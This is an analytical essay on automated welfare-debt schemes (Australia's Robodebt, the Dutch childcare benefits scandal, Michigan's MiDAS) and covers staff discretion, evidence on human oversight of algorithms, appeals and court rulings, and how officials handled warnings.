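*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), by the political scientist Michael Lipsky, is the classic account of discretion among public employees who deal directly with citizens, such as teachers, police officers and welfare workers. These employees have more cases than they can handle properly, and their rules do not settle every situation, so they develop routines and shortcuts. Lipsky argued that these habits in effect become the policy, whatever the legislature intended.

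In his account, front-line workers under pressure ration their time, favour clients who are likely to succeed, and fall back on stereotypes. A welfare worker may give a struggling parent another week to find a document, but decide within a minute that the next parent is a cheat.

In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis used Dutch student finance and traffic fines to describe what happens to this discretion when computers take over. At first, officials decide cases themselves. Later they enter details on a screen, and the software guides or limits their decisions. In the final stage the software decides almost every case, and the remaining staff design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public. The people who translate the law into software then make the important choices. Bovens and Zouridis saw an advantage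 in giving officials fewer opportunities to be arbitrary, but warned that such a system could be too rigid for unusual cases.

Robodebt fits this account well, because its designers decided which evidence counted as "suitable", which vulnerable groups would get help from staff, and how complicated a case had to be before a person saw it. Each choice affected thousands of people, although it did not look like a decision about any of them. A designer who makes the software ignore payslips harms everyone who relies on them, whereas a compliance officer who wrongly ignores one harms a single person and can be corrected on appeal.

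In the Netherlands, discretion over the amount of a claim also moved away from front-line staff, but it went to the legal specialists and managers who wrote their guidance. This did not require software, since an official with strict instructions can be about as rigid as a program.

Front-line staff may still know things that the designers do not. Centrelink workers had warned that data matching by computer would produce incorrect debts. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended "genuine and receptive consultation with frontline staff" when new programs are being designed, and better ways for staff to report problems later.

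### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

A scheme in Michigan allows a rough comparison between decisions made with and without human involvement. *System failure in the digital welfare state* (Bouwmeester, 2023) groups it with the Dutch and Australian scandals as a case of harsh enforcement with little room to consider unfairness to individuals.

Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to find fraud. According to Government Technology, it ran without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015 and decided some cases dating back to 2007. Bouwmeester lists demands of up to $187,000, evictions and divorces among the consequences.

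The system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud (Michigan Public, *State review*, 2016). The state later reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965 (Michigan Building Trades, *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims*, 2017). The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then turned to about 28,000 other cases that the computer had identified but in which staff had played some part. It reported interim results for about half of them in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

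| | Computer alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
| Findings overturned | 20,965 | 6,872 |
| Share overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The error rate was thus about half as high in cases with staff involvement. This difference is not a reliable measure of what the staff contributed, because nobody assigned cases to the two groups at random. Staff may have received more of the cases in which the claimant had replied or the evidence of fraud was stronger. The agency's phrase "some level of staff involvement" could also cover anything from a full investigation to a quick approval.

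Even so, an error rate of 47.5 percent is far too high for accusations of fraud. Among these cases, 72 percent of the reversed findings had relied on averaged wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them over that period, much as Robodebt spread a year's income over fortnights. Staff who worked from the averaged figure had little chance of noticing that it was wrong.

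The figures also help to explain why estimates of victims differ. If the interim error rate of 47.5 percent held for all 28,000 cases with staff involvement, about 13,300 of those findings were wrong. Adding the 20,965 wrong findings made by the computer alone gives roughly 34,000, the number of false accusations that Bouwmeester cites. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) puts the number of people wrongly accused at about 40,000 and reports a $20 million settlement.

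A claimant whose fraud finding is overturned may still have owed money, because people can be overpaid through an honest mistake. Fraud involves an intention to deceive, and a mismatch between two sets of records is weak evidence of that. In August 2015, the Michigan agency stopped deciding fraud cases by computer and assigned them to trained staff.

### Experiments on whether people correct wrong advice

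Researchers have tested whether people notice when software gives them bad advice. One worry is automation bias, the tendency to rely on a computer's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. Another is selective adherence, following the advice mainly when it agrees with one's own stereotypes.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both in three Dutch experiments, published as *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023). Participants made an imaginary personnel decision with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other information. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

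In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants were no more likely to follow advice from the algorithm than from the expert. The second, with 904, had the same result, but participants followed advice from either more readily when it matched stereotypes about an ethnic minority. In the third, 1,345 civil servants showed neither a preference for the algorithm nor this effect of stereotypes. That experiment took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal became a national issue, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

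These results show that people did not trust an algorithm more than a human expert, but people can trust both too much. The participants also saw the conflicting information next to the prediction, whereas a Robodebt officer who had no payslips, or had to ignore them, had nothing to compare with the averaged income.

Evidence from real decisions suggests that independent information helps reviewers catch errors. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied staff at an American child-protection hotline who received a computer-generated risk score for each call. A technical fault had caused the tool to display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They could judge the family's situation without the score, using details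 of the call and other records.

More recently, Gaudeul and colleagues at the European Commission's research centre ran an experiment with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, published in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025). Participants made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination.

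A reviewer can spot a wrong income figure from one payslip, but discrimination often becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, since each rejected applicant may have some plausible weakness. The Dutch staff who checked applications selected by the risk model also could not easily notice the effect of nationality from one file at a time.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the better of the two did alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. For welfare debts, this suggests using reviewers where they have a clear advantage, such as finding out when someone stopped working.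 They should probably not redo the arithmetic on undisputed figures.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that require such oversight and argued that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. The requirement may even make matters worse by making a faulty system seem legitimate. Green wants agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that they should use one at all and that any proposed oversight works.

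Robodebt partly supports Green's argument, because no amount of review would have made averaging lawful. But his objection is weaker when a reviewer can obtain new facts. Agencies can also test their reviewers by putting 100 cases with known errors into the normal queue, mixed with correct ones, and counting how many errors the reviewers find. If they find 60, the true detection rate is probably between about 50 and 70 percent. Without the correct cases, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything.

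### The case against discretion

Giving officials more freedom may harm people on benefits, because two officials can reach very different decisions on similar facts. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) gives an extreme example from American asylum courts, where one Miami judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Asylum cases depend more on credibility than debt cases do, but a benefits office with hundreds of reviewers would also have strict and lenient ones.

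Officials can be prejudiced too. Hemker and Rink (2017), in *Multiple Dimensions of Bureaucratic Discrimination*, emailed German welfare offices questions about benefits, using German and foreign-sounding names. The offices answered both groups about equally often but gave worse answers to people with foreign-sounding names, so an agency that only counted replies would have missed the difference.

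Favouritism may be harder to detect because the person who benefits has no reason to complain. Even without bribery or friendship, someone who writes a fluent letter or calls every day may get a reduction that an equally deserving but less confident person does not. Discretion is also slow and expensive, and it makes decisions harder to predict.

Defenders of fixed rules can also point out that human judgement made the harm worse in the Dutch scandal. Officials applied the label of malice or gross negligence by hand, mostly without proper grounds.

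However, the argument from equal treatment is weaker than it seems, because averaging and the all-or-nothing rule were both consistent yet treated people in very different situations as if they were the same.

An agency can also limit the risks without removing discretion. Written criteria reduce the differences between strict and lenient reviewers, for example by listing the facts they must establish before approving a debt. But the criteria must leave room for unexpected cases. The Dutch guidance about a contract for €6.50 an hour and an invoice for €5.90 was also a written criterion, and staff who followed it had to reach an absurd result.

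If reviewers have to write down why they reduced or upheld a debt, an auditor can look for prejudice and favouritism by comparing similar cases across offices, nationalities and reviewers. The agency can also give a random sample of cases to two reviewers who do not see each other's decisions. If they disagree in 30 percent of cases, the criteria are too vague or the training is poor, and the agency learns this without waiting for complaints.

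Another safeguard is to require a review whenever a person stands to lose more than a set amount, even if they do not ask for one. This protects people who do not open letters. A fixed sum is a crude measure, because a debt of A$500 can be serious for someone with no savings. The threshold could instead be half of what the person received in the period under review.

That threshold works quite well on the cases described so far. It would have triggered a review for the café worker, whose false debt was 90 percent of the benefit paid, for Deanna Amato, whose first alleged debt was more than 100 percent, and for a Dutch parent who lost 100 percent when their allowance fell to zero. Matthew Chaplin, who really had been overpaid, would not have had an automatic review, because the agency demanded only about a third of his benefit. Some false debts would fall below the threshold, so people would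 still need a way to ask for a review. The agency would also have to prevent staff from splitting a large debt into several smaller ones.

### How many reviewers a scheme needs

DHS sent 20,000 notices a week, so the number of reviewers it needed would have depended on how long each case took. At 30 minutes per case, review would have taken 10,000 hours a week, or about 286 reviewers working 35 hours each. At two minutes per case, it would have taken about 667 hours, or 19 reviewers.

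A reviewer can check in two minutes that the names match and the amount is not absurd, but cannot read a file, let alone call someone. A manager could still truthfully say that a person looked at every case, so an auditor should ask how long reviews take as well as whether they happen.

DHS could have afforded a half-hour review of every case. If a reviewer cost A$60 an hour, reviewing all of the roughly 867,000 planned cases would have cost A$26 million, less than 3 percent of the A$1 billion or so that DHS expected to save. If the average false debt was A$2,000, close to the average refund per person under Robodebt, reviews would have paid for themselves by preventing a false debt in at least 1.5 percent of cases. This calculation counts money wrongly taken from recipients as a loss, which a department that measures its success by savings may not do.

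A full investigation by the old method takes longer, because the officer may have to find a former employer and wait for records. At five hours per case, 20,000 cases a week would require about 2,860 officers, and the whole programme would cost A$260 million. At its actual capacity of about 30,000 investigations a year, DHS would have needed 29 years to complete the programme. The NACC concluded that investigating by hand first, and averaging only as a last resort, would have made the scheme "physically and economically untenable", quoted in Information Age's *Commission finds serious corrupt conduct in Robodebt rollout*.

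DHS did not avoid the staffing costs anyway. The online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many people on short-term contracts and through labour-hire firms to handle enquiries. These workers dealt with the consequences of debts that DHS could have had staff check before sending them out.

The Dutch benefits office had far fewer cases to review. It set an allowance at zero and reclaimed the money in about 2,800 cases a year. Two reviewers, each working 35 hours a week for 44 weeks, could have spent an hour on each case. The office could easily have afforded them, but they would have helped only if they had been free to award a partial allowance.

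An agency can also base the number of notices it sends on how many reviewers it has. With 100 reviewers and half an hour per case, the limit is 7,000 notices a week. To send more, managers have to hire more reviewers or show that some kinds of cases need less time.

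## Handling objections and appeals

People in both countries could challenge a debt, first within the agency and then before a court or tribunal, and some won. The Dutch benefits office appealed when parents won in the lower courts, and the Council of State ruled in its favour. In Australia, DHS accepted tribunal losses in individual cases but kept averaging other people's incomes.

### The seven elements of the Dutch rule

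Zijlstra, the professor who studied the case law for the 2020 committee, divided the all-or-nothing rule into seven legal elements. In a paper that the Dutch House of Representatives published with its report, Zijlstra traced three elements to statutes and four to rulings of the Council of State.

| Element | Origin |
|---|---|
| a. Parents must show that they had childcare costs, and how much | Statute |
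| b. If a required document is missing, wrong or incomplete, the office may reclaim the advance | Statute |
| c. The office may lower the entitlement even for very minor faults | Case law, from 2011 |
| d. If a recalculation leads to a reclaim, the parent owes the full amount of it | Statute |
| e. The office must reclaim, except where the unproved difference is very small | Case law, from 2008 for housing benefit and 2012 for childcare |
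| f. The office must reclaim the whole advance and may not consider proportionality | Case law, from 2011 |
| g. The courts may not consider proportionality either | Case law, as a consequence of f |

The three statutory elements alone would have allowed a proportional correction, but the Council of State made the rule harsher by letting small faults cost parents the whole allowance. In July 2011 it held that a provisional contract without an hourly price, a number of hours or a duration was not a contract, so the parent had no right to any allowance. It also expected the parent, the childminder and the agency to sign the contract and every change to it. The committee led by Piet Hein Donner later pointed out that the text of the law did not require signatures.

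In July 2013 the Council of State held that parents had to pay for childcare at the time or shortly afterwards, partly so that the office could check the use of public money. The parent in that case had not paid the personal contributions for 2008 and 2009 until 2013. The office sometimes checked claims five years late.

### How the Council of State excluded proportionality

Section 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act already required Dutch agencies to weigh the interests their decisions affected and to respect proportionality. But agencies had to weigh interests only as far as other statutes left room for it, and the Council of State held that the benefits legislation left no room.

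It first took this view in disputes about housing benefit, which came under the same general act as childcare allowance. In 2008 it found no provision that let the office waive a reclaim, and in August 2011 it added that the office could not reduce one either. In November 2012 it applied the duty to reclaim to childcare allowance. The following year it rejected a mother's argument that repayment had caused her serious financial hardship.

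Parents who relied on the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects property and requires a fair balance when the state interferes with it, also failed. In December 2014 the Council of State held that an advance payment was not property, so the office did not deprive parents of a possession by reclaiming it.

The Council of State gave its fullest statement of this position on 8 June 2016, in the case of a parent who had paid part of her childcare costs for 2009 to 2011. It held that the office could not take account of the costs she had proved, either when it set her allowance or when it reclaimed the money, and that her personal circumstances made no difference. The judges cited their 2011 ruling on housing benefit for the reclaim, but relied on their reading of the statutes for the allowance itself, where most of the harm arose.

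Zijlstra concluded that the court had applied no proportionality test at all, not even a light one. The Council of State cited the 2016 ruling in 46 later cases. Its rulings often cited earlier ones, and Zijlstra could not always tell from the references which ruling had established a point or why the judges had cited it.

### How the office and the court relied on each other

At a second hearing in the 2016 case, the benefits office told the judges that it had written no policy on partial payment because the law left it no choice. The highest court accepted the office's interpretation, and from then on the office could cite the ruling in answer to its critics.

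The court also gave weight to the office's convenience. In a 2014 ruling on late payments, it stressed that it was important for the office to settle each year's entitlement soon after the year ended.

Because the office never adopted a milder policy, the judges never had to decide whether one would be lawful. If it had awarded partial allowances, hardly any parent would have gone to court because the award was too generous, so the question might never have reached the judges. The office would still have risked objections from auditors or members of parliament, but it had more practical freedom than the rulings suggest.

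Some lower courts disagreed with the office. According to the Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), when parents won in those courts, the office appealed to the Council of State, which confirmed the all-or-nothing rule. The commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, also noted that the office seemed to have left its general instructions out of the files it gave to the courts. Without those instructions, judges could easily think a demand for repayment concerned only one family when it was part of a campaign against an agency's clients.

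Outside criticism came late. Zijlstra found no published commentary on these rulings before 2018, when a tax adviser, Elbert, attacked them in a tax journal. The law professor Scheltema criticised them in a lecture in April 2019, with several of the judges in the audience.

### The reversal of October 2019

On 23 October 2019 the Council of State abandoned the rule in two judgments, one of which involved a family facing a demand to repay €34,566. Parliament had not changed the relevant provisions, but the judges now interpreted them differently at both steps of the calculation.

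The judges held that section 1.7 of the Childcare Act, which ties the allowance to the parents' means and childcare costs, let the office award an allowance to a parent who had paid only part of those costs. The office had to consider proportionality when it did so.

They distinguished between what a parent owes under section 26 of the general act and what the office must reclaim, and held that in special circumstances the office could reclaim less than the full amount, or nothing.

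The judges said they made the change because of the serious financial consequences they had seen in many cases. They also cited two reports by the government's scientific council on debt and self-reliance, and the National Ombudsman's 2017 report. The oldest had appeared in June 2016, three weeks after the ruling that set out the strict line in full. The judges therefore had much of this evidence for two or three years while they continued to rule against parents.

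Most legal scholars welcomed the result, though Marseille wrote that it had "required some argumentative acrobatics". Gonzalez Perez denied that it was a reversal, arguing that the court had shown a human side in several rulings since 2013 and that the office, not the court, had insisted on strictness. One such ruling, in March 2017, held that if the office had unlawfully stopped a parent's advances partway through a year, it had to assess the months before the stop separately. But the judges said expressly that they were not applying proportionality, and Zijlstra was right to see these cases as exceptions to a hard line.

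### Were the judges free to rule otherwise?

Defenders of the judges can argue that lawmakers had left them no choice. The cabinet had refused to add a general hardship clause, and the act contained only a narrow one about the assets test. Judges who created a wider exception would have replaced parliament's decision with their own. The Dutch constitution also forbids courts to review whether acts of parliament are constitutional. Zijlstra adds that a specific statute normally takes precedence over a general one, so using section 3:4 to override the benefits legislation would have been contrary to the law.

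This defence is reasonable for the reclaim under section 26 but much weaker for the entitlement, where the law was less strict. In an example from Scheltema's lecture, a parent receives an allowance of €10,000 and must contribute €1,300, but can prove only €1,000 of it. Under the all-or-nothing rule, the parent repays €10,000. If the office had lowered the allowance in proportion to the €11,000 of proven costs, the parent would have kept about €9,735, and the "full amount" to repay under section 26 would have been €265. The judges could therefore have prevented most of the harm in such cases while still applying section 26 strictly.

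In November 2021 the Council of State published a study of its own childcare rulings. It concluded that it had kept to the strict line for too long, and the president of its judicial division, Bart Jan van Ettekoven, apologised to the parents. The district courts had published their own study the month before, which showed that their judges had mostly followed the Council of State.

The Venice Commission gave its opinion that same autumn, after the Dutch House asked whether administrative law protected citizens well enough. It considered the Netherlands a well-functioning state with strong safeguards for the rule of law, but examined problems in the work of lawmakers, officials and judges. It also discussed constitutional review by judges. Such review might help with a future statute that really is too harsh, but judges in 2016 could have reached a milder result by reading section 1.7 as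 they did three years later.

### What Australian tribunal members decided

Australians who disputed a debt first had to ask DHS to reconsider it. *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) reports that DHS required two internal reviews during Robodebt, although the law required only one. People could then appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which was independent and could replace the department's decision with its own.

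The tribunal had two levels. At the first, a member heard the applicant in private, the department did not attend, and the tribunal did not publish the result. The losing side could ask for a new hearing at the second level, where both sides had to appear and the tribunal usually published its decisions.

Between 2016 and 2022, first-level tribunal members questioned the legal basis for income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in the circumstances of the case in about 114, so averaging failed in 79 percent of these decisions. Justice Emilios Kyrou, who heads the tribunal's successor, cited these Royal Commission figures in a speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (Kyrou, 2024). Carney gives a lower figure of around 210 adverse rulings, perhaps because he counts only rulings that rejected the method outright.

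Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, made one of the most important of these rulings, so his later writing is partly an account of his own case. Before ruling, he used a power to demand legal submissions from DHS and invited it to attend. DHS did not attend, left two of his questions unanswered and did not address whether averaging was lawful.

On 8 March 2017 Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment or create a debt in law. He directed DHS to recalculate the debt without averaging, using fortnightly salary records that it had the legal power to obtain. The ruling came less than a year after the online system started, and more than two and a half years before the government stopped averaging.

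### How DHS contained its losses

Carney ruled that DHS's main method was unlawful. A DHS lawyer reviewed the ruling and found no error of law and no grounds for an appeal, but DHS applied it only to the person in that case.

DHS treated the other losses the same way. In May 2018 an official advised against an appeal because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena" and might undermine the whole approach. DSS began an appeal against a decision of 4 May 2018 but dropped it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

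The department's main justification was that tribunal members disagreed with each other. One member's decision does not bind the others, so a department that had to change its methods after every loss could face contradictory orders. But an appeal is the obvious way to settle a legal question on which members disagree, and only the department could appeal in these cases, since the applicants had won.

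DHS also said it did not appeal out of concern for applicants, who would have had to go through a second hearing. That can be a good reason in an ordinary case, but the Royal Commission felt "entitled to be cynical" about it. It thought DHS should in any event have weighed the applicants' comfort against the legality of a whole government programme.

Australian government agencies must behave as "model litigants", which includes helping a tribunal reach the right decision, so DHS had to tell the tribunal about earlier rulings even if it did not appeal them. The Royal Commission found that DHS breached this duty by not disclosing in later cases that it had lost earlier ones and had not appealed. The head of the department also had a legal duty to consider relevant tribunal decisions but did not know about these because staff had no system for passing them on. The Canberra Times' *Like reading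 your own obituary* quotes the commission's conclusion that DSS was "shielded from the adverse publicity" it would have received if the public had known how many such decisions there were.

Both agencies used their decisions about whether to appeal to influence precedent. The Dutch office appealed because it expected to win a ruling that would bind the lower courts, while DHS expected to lose such a ruling and so did not appeal. Each agency had hundreds or thousands of cases and could choose which ones to take further, whereas a parent or former student had only their own.

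### The Amato orders

DHS could not simply accept a loss in the Federal Court, because the court's judgments are public and carry far more weight than a tribunal's decisions. Madeleine Masterton applied to the court in February 2019. DHS recalculated her debt five days later and then wiped it, which let the government argue that the judge had nothing left to decide. In March, the government's own lawyers advised in a draft that she had a good chance of winning on income averaging. The Royal Commission concluded that DHS's strategy was to avoid a ruling on that question.

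Deanna Amato brought her case in June 2019. DHS had sent its letters to an old address, and she learned of the debt only when DHS took her entire tax refund of A$1,709.87 (Carney, 2019). DHS again recalculated the debt, this time to almost nothing, but her lawyers continued the case. The government conceded in late November, the week before the hearing.

On 27 November 2019 Justice Davies made the orders that both sides had agreed, declaring that the debt was "not validly made", that the order to seize the tax refund was invalid and that DHS had no basis for its 10 percent penalty, according to The Guardian's *Government admits robodebt was unlawful as it settles legal challenge* (2019). The debt was invalid for lack of evidence, since nobody could rationally have concluded from an averaged figure that the applicant owed money.

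The orders formally settled only Amato's debt, but the government had already announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts based on averaging alone. By then it had received advice that it had no arguable defence to Amato's claim, and another applicant could have used the same argument.

### The Prygodicz judgment

Lawyers filed a class action on the day of that announcement, with Katherine Prygodicz as one of six lead applicants. In a class action, a government cannot end the dispute by cancelling one applicant's debt, and a judge must approve any settlement.

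Justice Murphy approved a settlement in June 2021. The main claim was unjust enrichment, meaning that the government had received money it had no right to and should return it. This claim does not require proof that anyone behaved badly. Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* notes that Murphy called the applicants' additional claim of negligence "something of a distraction". The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* reports that, as part of the settlement, the government agreed to declarations that some of its decisions were invalid.

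Murphy thought ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was flawed. But he saw little in the material before him to prove that they "actually knew" the scheme was unlawful, according to an ABC News report reposted by the blog North Coast Voices. He was assessing the evidence available in 2021, before the Royal Commission had obtained internal documents and questioned witnesses.

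That new evidence reopened the case. In June 2026, the court set aside the original settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and approved a new one (Beach, 2026). The applicants had added a claim of misfeasance in public office. To win it, they would have had to show that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The parties settled again, so no judge had to decide that claim after a trial. The government had likewise conceded the Amato case before a judge could rule on averaging in a contested hearing.

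### Why hundreds of successful appeals changed so little

Carney calculates that only about one in 2,000 robodebts reached the tribunal. He uses a total of 794,000 debts, more than the 470,000 the government first promised to refund. With the Royal Commission's count of 545 tribunal decisions on averaging, the rate would still be only about one in 1,460.

Suppose each successful appeal corrects only one debt. If people appeal one in 2,000 of 794,000 unlawful debts and 79 percent of the appeals succeed, the tribunal corrects about 314 debts, or 0.04 percent. With a hundred times as many appeals and the same success rate, it would have corrected only 4 percent. If DHS had applied Carney's ruling to everyone in the same position, one appeal would have been enough to correct all their debts.

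Some people never received their letters, but there were many other reasons not to appeal. Internal reviews took time, and Carney reports that DHS sometimes refused to make, or delayed, the formal decision that a person needed before going to the tribunal. People who had lost their payslips may also have thought they could not win, although the tribunal often held that it was DHS that lacked evidence.

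A low appeal rate can also mislead managers. An agency that raises 100,000 debts and loses 50 appeals may report that judges or tribunals overturned only 0.05 percent of its decisions. Managers learn more from the share of appeals the agency loses and from whether the reasons for those losses apply to other cases. An auditor can ask for every appeal the agency lost in the past two years, group them by the reason for the loss, and check what the agency did for people with the same problem who didn't appeal.

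This would have revealed the fault in Australia but not in the Netherlands, where the office mostly won. There, an auditor would have needed to look at the sums involved, because a long series of wins in which families had to repay a year's allowance over a few hundred euros was itself a warning sign.

### Publishing rulings

Australia replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal in October 2024. The new tribunal must by law publish a decision if its president considers that it involves a significant conclusion of law or has significant implications for government policy. This requirement follows a recommendation of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme.

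The new tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by the end of June 2025 and had published 104 social security decisions by the end of July, or around 2 percent. This may be enough if the tribunal chooses well which decisions to publish, since most cases depend on individual facts. But outsiders cannot check the choice, and Carney points out that second-level social security hearings, which were public under the old tribunal, no longer are.

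Publishing appeal decisions would probably have shortened Robodebt, because journalists and legal aid lawyers were already looking for evidence against it. Publication did not have this effect in the Netherlands, where the Council of State published its rulings for years and almost no legal scholar wrote about them. Someone also has to read the decisions together and notice the pattern, and an ombudsman or a university could be paid to do this.

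### Test cases and guidance rulings

The new Australian tribunal also has a Guidance and Appeals Panel of two or three members, including the president or a deputy. The president can send it a case that raises an issue of wider importance, and the department must take part. Tribunal members other than judges must consider the panel's ruling in similar cases. The president must also inform ministers and agencies of systemic problems, and can refer those problems to the Administrative Review Council, which monitors how government agencies make decisions. The government ended funding for an earlier version of the council in the 2015–16 budget, in which it also announced Robodebt.

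Kyrou believes the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt by March 2017 if it had had these powers. He acknowledges that the department could still have avoided a panel ruling by settling with the applicant, as it tried to do with Masterton and Amato. The president could then have taken the problem to ministers and the council instead.

The first real test of this system was the dispute over income apportionment, the older method of spreading payslip earnings over fortnights. A senior panel of the old tribunal ruled against the department's calculation in 2024, and the department paused recovery of the affected debts. In December Kyrou made the matter his first referral to the council, which declined to investigate. Parliament later validated the method retrospectively. The process was a clear improvement on Robodebt because the tribunal found the problem and the department looked beyond the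 single case, but most of the people affected did not get their debts cancelled as a result.

The tribunal can also refer only the problems that reach it. It did not detect that the government had been unlawfully cancelling some unemployment payments by computer since April 2022. Test cases depend on people who are willing to sue and lawyers who can afford to represent them. Victoria Legal Aid, which is publicly funded, brought both the Masterton and Amato cases. The Royal Commission recommended that legal aid funding decisions take such work into account, but Carney notes that no law prevents a future government from directing legal aid bodies to stay out of public interest cases.

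### A duty to appeal or apply

Neither country's law clearly obliged an agency to extend a ruling to people who had not appealed. Under a simple version of such a duty, an agency that lost on a point affecting other cases would have a fixed period, perhaps three months, to either appeal or apply the ruling to everyone in the same position. If it appealed, it would have to stop collecting the disputed debts until the appeal was decided.

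DHS would have had to decide by June 2017 whether to appeal Carney's ruling or apply it. An appeal would have brought income averaging into a public hearing, and applying the ruling would have ended the practice.

One objection is that a single tribunal member may be wrong, and 114 of the decisions on averaging did favour DHS. An agency with a good case can appeal, but appeals take time and pausing collection costs money. The law could require, say, three rulings on the same point before the duty applies, a number DHS would have reached quickly.

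Governments may also object that a ruling is too expensive to apply. Carney describes how the British government refused to redesign Universal Credit, its main benefit for people of working age, after adverse rulings about irregular earnings, partly because rebuilding the system would have cost too much. Designers can reduce that cost by recording the rule and evidence behind each debt, so that the agency can search for all the debts a ruling affects. When the Royal Commission asked for the tribunal's Robodebt cases, staff had to search files by hand for suspiciously regular earnings because DHS had never labelled the cases.

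A duty to appeal rulings or apply them would have done little for Dutch parents, since the benefits office did appeal and the Council of State agreed with it. The parents needed the highest court to re-examine its own case law earlier. The judges said in 2019 that they had changed their minds after seeing severe consequences in case after case, but nobody had been responsible for compiling those cases. For any rule that prevents judges from considering individual circumstances, a court could ask its research staff to compile the cases every few years and report how much people lost and the faults that led to those losses.

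## Acting on warnings and stopping the scheme

Ministers and senior officials in both countries heard about serious problems years before they acted. The tables below show the time from each warning to the end of the practice. For the Netherlands, the end date is 23 October 2019, when the Council of State abandoned the all-or-nothing rule. For Australia, it is 19 November 2019, when the government announced that it would stop raising debts based on averaged income alone.

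### Seven years of Dutch warnings

The dates and responses come from the 2020 committee's report to the House of Representatives of the States General.

| Date | Who received it | Warning | Response | Time to the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 October 2012 | Frans Weekers, state secretary for finance | De Appelbloesem parents might have to repay about a normal year's salary | Sought a milder option, then agreed to full repayment | 7 years 1 month |
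| August 2013 | Lodewijk Asscher, minister of social affairs | Officials called full repayment "a very harsh penalty" for parents who did not know the rules | Asked for better information for parents | 6 years 2 months |
| December 2013 and June 2014 | Asscher | Letters about parents who had to repay between €8,000 and more than €30,000 | Replied that he could not act in individual cases | 5 years 10 months; 5 years 4 months |
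| 11 December 2014 | Eric Wiebes, Weekers's successor | Officials proposed basing the allowance on the costs parents had actually paid | Agreed to call Asscher if officials could not settle it; never called | 4 years 10 months |
| 13 March 2017 | Managers of the benefits office | An internal memo urged compensation for the CAF 11 parents | Kept assessing parents one by one | 2 years 7 months |
| 9 August 2017 | Wiebes, then his successor Menno Snel | The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families | Apologised to some parents and treated the case as isolated | 2 years 2 months |

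Weekers at first wanted to be lenient, and on 17 December 2012 he agreed to ask the De Appelbloesem parents only for their unpaid contributions. Two days later the Council of State upheld a full reclaim from one parent. His officials then advised him that the law left no other option, although the ruling did not by itself make a smaller reclaim unlawful.

The proposal of late 2014 came closest to ending the rule. It followed reclaims from clients of De Parel, a childcare organisation. Under it, parents would have repaid roughly the contribution they had failed to pay, except in cases of fraud. Wiebes had already wondered in the margin of a memo why they had to repay everything.

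In January 2015, officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs and Employment made clear that they did not want to change the law. Nobody told Wiebes, so he did not make the call he had promised. Asscher testified that nobody had put the proposal to him. In July, Asscher's officials told him that a milder rule was no longer a priority for Wiebes, though the head of the tax authority later said he did not know where that claim came from. The proposal failed without either minister rejecting it. If officials had set a date for the two ministers to decide, Wiebes would at least have learned of the disagreement.

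Wiebes raised the subject again in January 2016, but officials convinced him at a meeting that the De Parel parents were malicious. According to slides they probably showed him, 87 percent of these parents had no entitlement, even after objections. This was weak evidence of bad faith, because under the all-or-nothing rule a parent who had paid 99 percent of the costs could count as having no entitlement.

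Meanwhile, Asscher's ministry was working on a new way of funding childcare, which he had announced in September 2014. By September 2016, about 20,000 parents had childcare debts they could not pay off in the normal way. The new system would not have helped them, as Asscher later acknowledged, and the government dropped it in April 2018.

### The memo of March 2017

Sandra Palmen, who later became the state secretary responsible for redress, was the benefits office's technical coordinator when its managers asked her to examine CAF 11, which took her four months. On 8 March 2017 the Council of State ruled that the office had stopped a CAF 11 parent's payments improperly, and five days later Palmen sent her memo. She wrote that the office had acted reprehensibly and left objections unanswered for two years. She advised it to offer compensation and review how it worked.

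The managers discussed the memo the next day. The office's director, Gerard Blankestijn, said they discussed it only as a matter of process. The managers then invited the parents' lawyer to talks about a solution and asked her for more documents, but she broke off the talks.

The memo was missing from the files of the managers' meetings. It resurfaced in June 2019 and appeared in a factsheet for Snel, but not in the next set. The House did not receive the full text until December 2020, almost three years and nine months after Palmen wrote it. About a year earlier, by 24 December 2019, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received their compensation.

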